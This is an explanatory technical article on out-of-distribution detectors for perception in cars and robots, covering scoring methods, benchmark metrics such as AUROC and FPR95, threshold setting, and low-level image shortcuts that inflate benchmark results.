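# Validity of Out-of-Distribution Detection Benchmarks for Anomalies in Driving and Robot Perception

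## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is tested

In machine learning, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognizing when a trained model receives an input unlike its training data. Suppose a car has a camera and a neural network trained on daytime pictures of cars and pedestrians. If a dog runs into the road, the network has no category for it, so its output for that part of the image will be wrong or, at best, uninformative. Later, the car enters fog and a pedestrian appears as a pale smudge. The network has the correct category for this input but may not choose it.

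An OOD detector runs alongside the network, scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises a flag when the score is high enough. The car's designers decide how the car responds to a flag. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes a driving system that issues an alert and hands control to a human. Researchers have published many detectors and compare them mostly on public image collections that have little to do with roads. It is unclear whether good results on these collections predict useful warnings in the car.

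### From image to score

An image classifier works in stages. Early layers turn pixels into numbers that describe edges and textures, and later layers combine those into more abstract quantities. The last layer but one holds a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, the features $z(x)$, which summarise the image $x$. From these the final layer computes one number per known class, the logit $f_c(x) = w_c \cdot z(x) + b_c$, with weights $w_c$ and $b_c$ learned in training. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

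$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

An object detector in a car does roughly this for every candidate box in the image, and a segmentation network does it for every pixel.

The softmax probabilities add up to one over the known classes, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these". If the only classes are "car" and "pedestrian", it has to divide all the probability for the dog between them, not necessarily evenly. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits and found that it gave its top class a probability of 91% on average. A developer who treats the softmax output as the chance of being right will therefore miss many out-of-distribution inputs.

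An OOD detector adds a separate rule on top. In the form that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) give in *OpenOOD v1.5*, it needs a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\text{flag } x \text{ as OOD if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \text{ otherwise treat it as in-distribution}$$

In-distribution (ID) inputs are drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Developers usually set the threshold $\lambda$ from ID data alone, so that a large share of these inputs, commonly 95%, passes without a flag. Several of the papers behind the scores below use the opposite sign, giving familiar inputs high values.

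**Maximum softmax probability.** Hendrycks and Gimpel kept the softmax output but used it only for ranking. Even when the top probability is misleadingly high for strange inputs, it tends to be higher still for ordinary ones. The score is

$$S(x) = -\max_c p(c \mid x)$$

**Energy.** Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the network gives "car" a logit of 10 and "pedestrian" a logit of 2, the probability of "car" is about 0.9997. With logits of 5 and −3 it is exactly the same, although the second image excited the network far less. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the lost information:

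$$S(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$$

The energies of the two invented images are about −10 and −5, so the second counts as less familiar. Liu and colleagues give a real example, comparing a photograph from the classifier's own dataset with a picture of a house number from another dataset. The top softmax probabilities were nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

**Distance in feature space.** A third family ignores the class outputs and asks how far the features lie from those of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, then took the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

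$$S(x) = \min_c \,(z(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test of that assumption, found that it did not hold, and dropped it. They scale every feature vector to length one and score an image by the Euclidean distance from its vector to that of the $k$-th nearest training image, $S(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$, with $k = 50$ in one of their main experiments.

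These scores all use the same internal numbers, so they can only detect differences that the network has kept. If the dog's features land in the middle of the pedestrian cloud, its logits will also look like a pedestrian's, and none of the scores in their basic form will flag it. Lee and colleagues also combine distances from earlier layers, which helps in some cases.

### Kinds of unfamiliarity

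The dog is an example of **semantic shift**, a change in what the image shows, such as an object of a class the model does not know. The fog is an example of **covariate shift**, a change in how known things look while the correct label stays valid. In symbols, covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ but not the relation of labels to inputs $p(y \mid x)$. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that has learned to recognise cars by day, for which a bicycle brings semantic shift and nightfall brings covariate shift. Rain, blurred cameras and a loose, vibrating sensor mount can also cause covariate shift.

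Papers use these terms differently. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, call the dog a "novelty" and keep "semantic shift" for known classes with odd attributes, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter coats when the training pictures were taken in summer. Under the definitions above, both examples are covariate shift, because "truck" and "pedestrian" are still the correct labels.

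Most research in the field aims to detect only semantic shift. Yang and colleagues call this the mainstream view and explain that people generally want a classifier to cope with changes in appearance and to refuse only when none of its classes is correct. Zhang and colleagues accordingly count an image with covariate shift as in-distribution, because a blurry image of a dog still shows a dog. A standard benchmark therefore tests whether the detector flags a dog in the road. It either leaves out a pedestrian in fog or, in an extended version, labels the pedestrian as normal.

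**Near-OOD** test sets closely resemble the training data, and **far-OOD** test sets plainly differ from it. Papers draw the line between them in different ways. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of a widely used test suite, near-OOD sets have semantic shift only, and far-OOD sets add an obvious change of visual style. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) sorts dataset pairs by how readily a group of classifiers confuses the OOD images with known classes. Zhang and colleagues group test sets by content for small datasets. They found that too ambiguous for ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, so there they grouped the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. This is a reasonable way to build a hard test, but it makes the claim that detectors do worse on near-OOD data partly true by construction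 for ImageNet.

None of these terms implies danger. An **operational anomaly** is an input encountered in use that can make the perception model fail in a way that matters for safety. The dog is one, and so is the pedestrian in fog if the network can miss them. An unfamiliar sculpture on a roundabout is a semantic shift but probably harmless. If the network overlooks an ordinary pedestrian on a clear day, the failure is dangerous even though the input is in-distribution. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that a monitor should be judged by how well it catches wrong predictions, whether or not the input was unusual.

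### The benchmark recipe

Nearly every comparison of OOD detectors for image classifiers follows the same steps:

1. Train a classifier on the training split of dataset A.
2. Take A's test split as the normal inputs.
3. Take another public dataset B, with no classes in common with A, as the anomalous inputs.
4. Compute $S(x)$ for every image in both sets.
5. Report how well the scores separate the two.

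The usual summary metrics are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a random image from B scores higher than a random image from A, and FPR95 is an error rate at one fixed threshold.

Hendrycks and Gimpel set the pattern for later tests by pairing existing datasets. They paired CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, with photographs of scenes, and got an AUROC of 95%. Pairing handwritten digits with letters from printed typefaces gave 85%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that earlier work on anomalies for deep classifiers often had only poor or proprietary data, and that re-using existing datasets made evaluation easier. The images are public, and labelling them takes almost no work because the dataset an image came from determines whether it counts as anomalous.

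An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector's test score means little if the OOD images show the same classes as the normal ones. The CIFAR-10 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues uses 9,000 test images as normal. Its near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two other collections of small object photographs, and its far-OOD images show digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The benchmark leaves out 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scene collection because their content overlaps with CIFAR's classes. It also sets aside separate images for tuning, whereas several early papers chose their detectors' settings on the same images they reported results for.

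This test procedure is still standard. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) uses the same suite to compare four ways of training a classifier. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a new detector's AUROC and FPR95 on two CIFAR and two ImageNet benchmarks.

### What it would take for the result to carry over

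Psychologists have long used the term validity for the question of what can be concluded from a test score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the idea to machine learning. They adopt the view that validity belongs to an inference from a score and not to the dataset, so it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without saying what it is valid for. They write this as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where the measurement $M$ of a set of models $F$, together with assumptions $A$, yields the inference $I$. The researcher has to state $I$ exactly, list the assumptions it needs, and collect evidence for and against each of them. Where the evidence is weak, the researcher has to narrow the inference.

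The most modest inference from a test is that the measured error approximates the error on further images from the same source. This holds if the test images are independent of the detector, form a random sample from a fixed source, and are numerous enough. For the recipe, this means that a detector that separates A's test images from B's will do about as well on more images from A and B, but people don't buy detectors for that purpose.

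People want to infer from "this detector separates A from B" that "this detector, in a car, will flag the inputs that cause hazards". But the test result can depend heavily on the choice of B. Sun and colleagues ran the Mahalanobis score on one CIFAR-10 network against two collections of scene photographs, and the AUROC was 98.6% on iSUN and 69.6% on Places365. With a gap that large between two sets of scenery, it is hard to see how either figure could represent performance on dogs on a road without further argument. Wang and colleagues complain that OOD benchmarks do not specify which kind of shift they are meant to capture, or how it relates to any real scenario. Repeating the test does not help with this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey about the evaluation of language models, makes the general point that a benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out much of what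 it is supposed to cover.

Researchers in safety assurance care because their job is to defend this kind of step. To get an autonomous system approved, its developers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that this argument holds only within the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions the system is designed for, and that OOD detection is one way to notice when the system has left it. They use traffic signs to show how the ODD can differ from what the model has learned. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few training examples for the network to learn it. The network may also handle a particular sign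 badly because the training settings with the best overall score happened to leave that gap. Developers who cite a detector as protection in a safety case have to state which of these situations it catches, and an AUROC on house numbers is not obviously evidence about any of them.

The benchmark result counts as such evidence only if several conditions hold. The metric has to reflect performance at the single threshold the car will use. Dataset B has to differ from A in the way real surprises differ from training data, and not through an incidental property of the image files. The labels have to be right about which inputs should be flagged, which is hard to decide for the pedestrian in fog. High scores have to fall on the inputs that the network gets wrong, because flagging an image it handles correctly protects no one. In a driving test, the unusual objects have to resemble what turns up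 on roads, whether researchers filmed them or pasted them in. The detector has to catch the errors that endanger people, since a missed dog in the lane matters more than a missed bin on the far pavement. The test also has to contain enough anomalies to estimate the true detection rate with useful precision.

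## What AUROC and FPR95 measure and what they leave out

A detector in a car runs at one threshold, which its developers fix before the car encounters any anomaly. AUROC measures how well the detector ranks test images, without using any particular threshold. FPR95 uses one threshold, but derives it from the test images.

### From scores to a curve

Suppose a test has four OOD images and five ID images. The table lists them from most to least unfamiliar. The last two columns show what the detector flags if the threshold is set to that row's score.

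| Score | Image | Share of OOD images flagged | Share of ID images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | OOD | 25% | 0% |
| 0.90 | OOD | 50% | 0% |
| 0.80 | ID | 50% | 20% |
| 0.70 | OOD | 75% | 20% |
| 0.60 | ID | 75% | 40% |
| 0.50 | ID | 75% | 60% |
| 0.40 | OOD | 100% | 60% |
| 0.30 | ID | 100% | 80% |
| 0.10 | ID | 100% | 100% |

If OOD is the "positive" class, the third column is the true positive rate (TPR) and the fourth is the false positive rate (FPR). Plotting TPR against FPR gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, rises with every OOD image and moves right with every ID image. AUROC is the area under it, which *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) writes as a sum of trapezoids over the thresholds $t$:

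$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_t (\text{FPR}_t - \text{FPR}_{t-1}) \cdot \frac{\text{TPR}_t + \text{TPR}_{t-1}}{2}$$

Here the curve moves right in five steps of 20%, at heights of 50%, 75%, 75%, 100% and 100%, so the area under it is 80%. Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 20 ways to pick one OOD and one ID image, and the OOD image has the higher score in 16 of them. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 80% if the top score were 9,500 instead of 0.95.

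AUPR is the area under the curve of precision (the share of flags that are right) against recall (another name for the TPR). As the threshold falls and the detector catches the four OOD images one by one, its precision is 100%, 100%, 75% and 57%, which averages to an AUPR of 83%. If there were ten times as many ID images with the same spread of scores, the AUROC would not change, but the AUPR would drop to 59% because there would be ten times as many false flags at each threshold.

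Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUPR alongside AUROC for this reason. In their test of CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes, two thirds of the images were OOD and the AUPR for detecting them was 97%. In a test of film reviews against product reviews, only 11% of the texts were OOD and the AUPR was 60%. The AUROC was 95% in both tests. AUPR therefore reflects how common anomalies are, but only in the test, where their share depends on how many files the second dataset happens to contain.

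FPR95 is the FPR at the threshold where the TPR reaches 95%. With only four OOD images, reaching 95% means detecting all four, so the threshold must drop to 0.40. At that threshold the detector also flags three of the five ID images, so FPR95 is 60%.

### Two meanings of FPR95

That calculation follows Zhang and colleagues, who treat OOD inputs as positive. FPR95 is then a false alarm rate, the share of normal inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the anomalies. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats ID inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is a miss rate, the share of anomalies that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal inputs. The threshold has to rise above 0.80 for the detector to accept all five ID images in the table. The detector then also accepts two of the four OOD images,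 so FPR95 under this definition is 50%.

Switching the positive class and reversing the sign of the scores does not change AUROC because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, the same pairs remain in the right order.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in the literature, along with papers that do not specify which one they use. They list the first version of OpenOOD among the papers that treat ID as positive. Version 1.5 treats OOD as positive, so readers should check the convention before comparing FPR95 figures across the two versions. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) treats ID as positive and reports "FNR@95", which is what Zhang and colleagues call FPR95. Both conventions were still in use in 2026, when *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*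 counted accepted anomalies and *What Information Matters?* counted flagged normal inputs.

When FPR95 treats in-distribution (ID) images as the positive class, its threshold can be set on normal images alone, which is the usual practice. If anomalies are the positive class instead, the threshold must catch 95% of them, so setting it requires having the anomalies already. The 95% figure is a convention in both versions, and *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, calls the resulting threshold arbitrary.

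### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Suppose detector A scores 90% of anomalies above every normal input and the other 10% below every normal input, so its AUROC is 90%. Detector B's scores instead overlap gradually, following two Gaussian distributions of equal variance, one for normal inputs and one for anomalies. If the anomaly mean is $d$ standard deviations above the normal mean, the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $d = 1.81$, detector B's AUROC is also 90%.

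| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 90% | 90% |
| FPR95 with OOD as positive (normal inputs flagged) | 100% | 43% |
| FPR95 with ID as positive (anomalies accepted) | 10% | 43% |
| Anomalies caught when 0.1% of normal inputs are flagged | 90% | 10% |

To catch 95% of anomalies, detector A needs a threshold low enough to include its lowest-scoring anomalies, and at that threshold it flags every normal input. Detector B needs a threshold 1.64 standard deviations below the anomaly mean, which is only 0.17 standard deviations above the normal mean, so it flags 43% of normal inputs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, A does better. B's threshold is then 3.09 standard deviations above the normal mean, and B catches only 10% of anomalies, while A still catches 90%.

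So the two versions of FPR95 rank these detectors in opposite orders, although their AUROCs are equal. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested in a footnote that an AUROC of 90% or more is "excellent", though they called this standard debatable and imprecise. Detector B barely meets it, yet misses nine anomalies in ten at a strict threshold.

AUROC and FPR95 can also disagree for real detectors. Liang and colleagues tested the maximum softmax score on a network trained on CIFAR-100. Against crops of Tiny ImageNet photographs, the AUROC was 82.0%, and the detector accepted 66.6% of the anomalies at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. Against pure Gaussian noise, the AUROC was slightly better, at 84.3%, but the detector accepted 99.2% of the noise. This can happen if the noise images all get similar scores that rank them as more anomalous than most normal images but less anomalous than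 the oddest 5%. A developer who looked only at AUROC would conclude that the detector handles noise a little better than photographs, and would miss that it rejects less than 1% of the noise at this threshold.

### When anomalies are rare

A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. A threshold that accepts 95% of normal frames flags the other 5%, about 1,800 an hour, or one every two seconds.

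How many of those flags are right depends on how common anomalies are. If a fraction $\pi$ of frames is anomalous, and the detector flags a fraction $r$ of anomalous frames and $f$ of normal ones, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose one frame in 100,000 is anomalous. With a false positive rate of 5%, only about one in 5,000 of a detector's flags is right, even if it catches every anomaly. With a rate of 0.1%, there would be 36 false flags an hour at 10 frames per second, and about one flag in 110 would be right for detector A and one in 1,000 for detector B. For half the flags to be right, a detector that catches every anomaly would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000. The CIFAR-10 benchmark's 9,000 normal images are too few to measure such a rate.

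These figures treat each frame as a separate event, although consecutive frames are related. A dog that stays in view for three seconds appears in 30 frames, and a shadow that causes one false flag probably causes several in a row. A car that waits for a run of flags before acting would have far fewer alarms than 1,800 an hour. The size of the reduction depends on how errors cluster in time, which a benchmark of unrelated photographs can't measure. Such a benchmark also can't measure detection delay, which matters because a correct flag is of little use once the car has reached the dog.

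AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are, and researchers disagree on whether this is a strength. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) calls it desirable that class imbalance does not affect the metric. *What Information Matters?* warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare. Both points seem right. When anomalies become rarer, the detector's ranking does not get worse, but its flags become less reliable because the same false positive rate produces many more false flags for every true one.

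### The choice of threshold

The usual metrics, AUROC and FPR95, don't require teams to choose a threshold before seeing the test images, although a benchmark could. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, and FPR95 is computed at a threshold set from the test scores. If OOD is the positive class, that threshold even changes from one OOD dataset to the next, but a car can't know in advance which kind of anomaly it will meet.

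Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured how much this matters using ODIN, a detector proposed by Liang and colleagues that rescales the logits and slightly alters the pixels before computing the softmax score. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers (SVHN) as the anomalies, ODIN's AUROC was 89.9%.

| How the threshold was set | House numbers missed | Normal images flagged |
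|---|---|---|
| On the house numbers themselves, where both error rates are equal | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| On normal images, accepting 95% of them | 50.9% | 5.0% |
| On CIFAR-100 as a stand-in for anomalies | 17.0% | 19.6% |

A developer who does not know what the anomalies will be can use only the last two rules. The AUROC is 89.9% under every rule, but the miss rate under one of these two is three times that under the other. At ten frames a second, the rule that misses fewer anomalies would flag about 7,000 normal frames an hour.

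Setting the threshold on normal data can at least bring a guarantee about false alarms. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep back $n$ normal images for calibration and turn each new score into a p-value:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration images that score at least } S(x)}{1 + n}$$

A small p-value means that few normal images look as strange as the input. In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) use a similar conversion. The developer chooses a significance level $\alpha$ instead of a raw score threshold, and the detector flags inputs whose p-value is below $\alpha$. Magesh and colleagues prove that, with enough calibration images, their procedure keeps the false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ with high probability. They used 5,000 images, which can produce a p-value no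 smaller than 1 in 5,001, so a target of one false alarm in 100,000 frames would need a much larger set.

The guarantee holds only if normal inputs during use come from the same distribution as the calibration images, so a threshold set on dry days may flag far more than the promised share of normal images in rain. It also covers only false alarms. Magesh and colleagues state that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without prior knowledge of the possible anomalies.

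Few studies yet test whether a threshold transfers. *AnomalyClaw* (2026), which presents a general-purpose system for finding visual anomalies, notes that a detector can fail at threshold transfer whatever its AUROC, but leaves full measurement of this to later work. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) goes further, reporting threshold-based decisions and detection delay separately from AUROC for a simulated lunar lander steered by a trained policy. One of its detectors raises an alarm when its score exceeds the highest score on held-out normal data, a rule that a developer could apply in practice.

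### What an average hides

Benchmarks usually test a detector on several OOD datasets and average the results. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, report as their main results the mean AUROC over the near-OOD datasets and the mean over the far-OOD datasets. A detector with an AUROC of 98% on five datasets and 50%, which is chance level, on a sixth would average 90%.

A detector's performance can vary widely between OOD datasets. Magesh and colleagues compared detectors at a fixed false alarm rate of 10%. With one CIFAR-10 network, the energy score detected 97% of the scene images from LSUN but only 42% of the house-number images. Their method, which combines energy with many other scores, detected between 95% and 98% on each of the four OOD datasets. An average over the datasets would have shown that the combination is better, but not that the energy score alone misses most of the house-number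 images.

A mean score over a dataset can also hide a detector's failures on particular classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) introduced NINCO, a test set for ImageNet classifiers with 5,879 images in 64 OOD classes, and reported results for each class. The detector with the best mean combined the Mahalanobis distance with a vision transformer. At the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, mostly because the classifier took them for sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which the classifier confused with bagels. Each class makes up only a sixty-fourth of the mean, so a detector could accept every image in one class and its mean would worsen by less than two percentage points.

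This hardly matters if the missed class is a donut. But Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested simple artificial images that any detector ought to reject, such as a completely black frame, which a car might get from a broken or covered camera. With a different network, the Mahalanobis distance detector accepted every black image, while plain maximum softmax accepted none. They propose treating such images as unit tests, which a detector fails if it accepts more than 10% of them, and reporting the number of failures separately. This seems sensible for any anomaly that developers can name in advance, since a good average on other anomalies does not make up for missing it.

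An object detector may ignore an unknown object altogether, leaving no detection to score. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that AUROC and FPR95 do not count these misses.

### Other measures

Recall at a fixed, low false positive rate is the most direct replacement. The developer decides how many false flags are acceptable, sets the threshold on normal data and reports the share of anomalies caught. In the last row of the comparison between detectors A and B, this share was 90% for one and 10% for the other. Magesh and colleagues report this kind of figure, but their 10% false positive rate would mean 3,600 false flags an hour at ten frames a second. The result also describes only one operating point, and another car may need a different one.

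As a compromise, **partial AUROC** uses the area under the ROC curve only up to a chosen maximum false positive rate. Dividing that area by the maximum gives the average recall over the range. With a limit of 1%, detector A scores 90% and detector B about 21%. The score still depends on which anomalies are in the test, and it still does not determine which threshold to use.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the **Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC)**. Their concern is that a perfect AUROC guarantees only that one good threshold exists. If all normal scores lie just below 0.50 and all anomalies just above it, a tiny error in the threshold ruins the detector. They therefore put scores on a scale from 0 to 1, plot the false positive rate and the false negative rate (FNR, the share of anomalies missed) against the threshold, and average the two areas:

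$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 \text{FPR}(t)\,dt + \int_0^1 \text{FNR}(t)\,dt\right)$$

Lower is better, and a random detector gets 0.5. The integrals have a simple meaning. The first equals the mean score of the normal inputs, and the second equals one minus the mean score of the anomalies, so

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 + \bar{S}_{\text{ID}} - \bar{S}_{\text{OOD}}}{2}$$

AUTC thus measures only how far apart the two averages are, which makes it a poor guide to the few very strange normal inputs that cause false alarms at a strict threshold. In the paper's own results on Tiny ImageNet, AUTC ranks the detector SNGP above ODIN, at 26% against 34% (lower is better). But with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, SNGP missed 14.1% of the anomalies and ODIN only 4.3%.

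The authors also acknowledge that AUTC gives misses and false alarms equal weight and changes when someone rescales the scores. Squaring every score in the nine-image table would lower the AUTC from 0.36 to 0.34 without changing any decision the detector could make. Their recommendation looks more useful for a car than AUTC itself. They recommend reporting AUTC together with error rates at one threshold, which should be the same for all OOD datasets and should not depend on the anomalies in the final test.

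AUROC is still useful in research. It depends only on how a score ranks the images, so it can compare methods whose scores are on different scales. Softmax probabilities, for example, lie between 0 and 1, while energies and distances have no such bounds. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) uses AUROC for this reason. AUROC also draws on every test image, whereas recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% depends on the nine or so normal images out of 9,000 that score as most anomalous, and one mislabelled image among them can change it. AUROC therefore suits a researcher testing whether a new score separates two collections better than an old one, before anyone has decided how many false alarms are acceptable.

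## Low-level image statistics as shortcuts in far-OOD tests

A high AUROC means the detector's score separates two collections of image files. The collections differ in what the images show and in how they were made and processed, and a detector can do well on the test by using differences in processing alone.

With CIFAR-10 as the normal set and MNIST as the anomalous one, a detector can separate the two without using the shape of any digit. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs 32 pixels wide. MNIST consists of grey handwritten digits 28 pixels wide, which researchers enlarge and copy into three identical colour channels. A rule that flags any image with three equal channels would catch every digit and hardly any photographs. Other pairs of datasets differ in less obvious ways. Shrinking a large photograph changes the sharpness of its edges, JPEG compression leaves a faint grid of blocks,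 and some collections have plain backgrounds while others fill the whole frame. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the far-OOD sets in their CIFAR-10 benchmark differ from CIFAR-10 in low-level statistics as well as in meaning, and that this makes them easier to detect.

Such a cue is a shortcut if it separates the two test sets but would be missing when the car's own camera records an anomaly. A frame showing a dog on the road has the same resolution, compression and colour settings as every other frame the car records.

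### House numbers with a higher likelihood than the training images

The clearest demonstration of the problem came from generative models, which learn a probability density $p(x)$ over their training images. An old proposal for OOD detection is to flag any input with a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, which computes the density exactly. They reported the density in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/D$, where $D$ is the number of colour values in the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10). Lower values mean a more likely image.

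A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 bits per value on CIFAR-10's test images and 2.39 on SVHN, a set of house-number images it had never seen. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the model assigned higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images, and over 3,072 values the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. Similarly, a model trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, averaged 2.96 bits on FashionMNIST's test images and 1.83 on MNIST digits. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, as did the average of five separately trained Glow models. A model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

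Nalisnick and colleagues explain this with a second-order approximation. If the training distribution $p^*$ and another distribution $q$ have the same mean image $x_0$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\{\nabla^2_{x_0} \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the pixels. For a simplified version of Glow, they show that the curvature term is negative, so a collection with less pixel variance gets a higher likelihood. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same mean, and SVHN has the lower variance in all three colour channels. The explanation also makes a prediction, that fading an image towards grey should raise its likelihood, and the experiment confirmed it. The derivation does not cover the standard version of Glow, though it behaves the same way.

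A year later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argued in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that a detector should check whether an image's likelihood is close to the usual value for normal images, rather than whether it is high. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 55 units away from it. An image whose likelihood is far above the usual value is therefore as suspicious as one whose likelihood is far below it.

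### Background and complexity

Ren, Liu and colleagues, in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), attributed the high likelihoods that models assign to some out-of-distribution images to the background. In FashionMNIST and MNIST, the likelihood of an image closely follows its share of black pixels, and digits leave more of the frame black than clothes do. They trained a second model on randomly altered copies of the training images, which keep the background statistics but lose much of the object. They then used the ratio of the two models' likelihoods as the score, so that the background's contribution roughly cancels. The AUROC for detecting digits rose from 9.1% to 99.6%.

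Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, proposed a broader explanation, that simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. They tested this on images of random noise, averaging the pixels in blocks of increasing size. A model trained on CIFAR-10 gave the images steadily higher likelihoods as the blocks grew to 32×32 pixels, at which point each image was a single colour. None of the images depicted anything, so their content cannot explain the trend.

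They then measured complexity as $L(x)$, the size of the losslessly compressed image file in bits per dimension. Across twelve collections, its correlation with the likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10. This suggests subtracting the file size:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

with $\log_2 p(x)$ also in bits per dimension. A house number now counts as anomalous if the model needs many more bits for it than an all-purpose compressor would. With Glow, the AUROC on house numbers went from 8.3% to 95.0%. It depended on the compressor, however, and was only 78.7% with PNG.

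*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) points out that both corrections compare the trained model with a stand-in for the OOD distribution. In Serrà and colleagues' method, the stand-in gives an image a probability proportional to $2^{-L(x)}$, where $L(x)$ is the total number of bits. Both corrections therefore assume something about what anomalies look like. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, and again corrected for it.

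### Resizing artefacts and tests within one collection

Processing can create a cue that was not in the original photographs. For example, an image can be shrunk from 256 to 32 pixels by keeping every eighth pixel. Neighbouring pixels in the result were eight pixels apart in the original, so fine textures turn into jagged noise. Averaging each block of eight by eight pixels instead gives a smooth result, so a detector could tell the two versions of the same photograph apart.

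LSUN-R and TIN-R, two OOD sets often paired with CIFAR-10, consist of larger photographs shrunk to 32 pixels. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) warned in *CSI* that the resizing had left artefacts. The CIFAR benchmarks of Zhang and colleagues use neither set, but they include Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide. Anyone testing a 32-pixel network on those images still has to choose a resizing method.

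Another way to avoid such cues is to take the normal and anomalous images from the same collection. Ahmed and Courville's *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) includes an experiment that treats each of ten types of car, such as jeep, limousine and ambulance, in turn as the anomaly. All the images came from one source, so the detector had to rely mostly on what the cars looked like. Adding a self-supervised task to the training made the classifier more accurate on the known cars in all ten cases, and the softmax score detected the unknown type better in nine. This suggests that the test results depend on what the network has learned about cars. The test is not completely free of low-level cues, since race cars probably appear against different backgrounds from limousines, but those differences come from the scenes rather than the image files.

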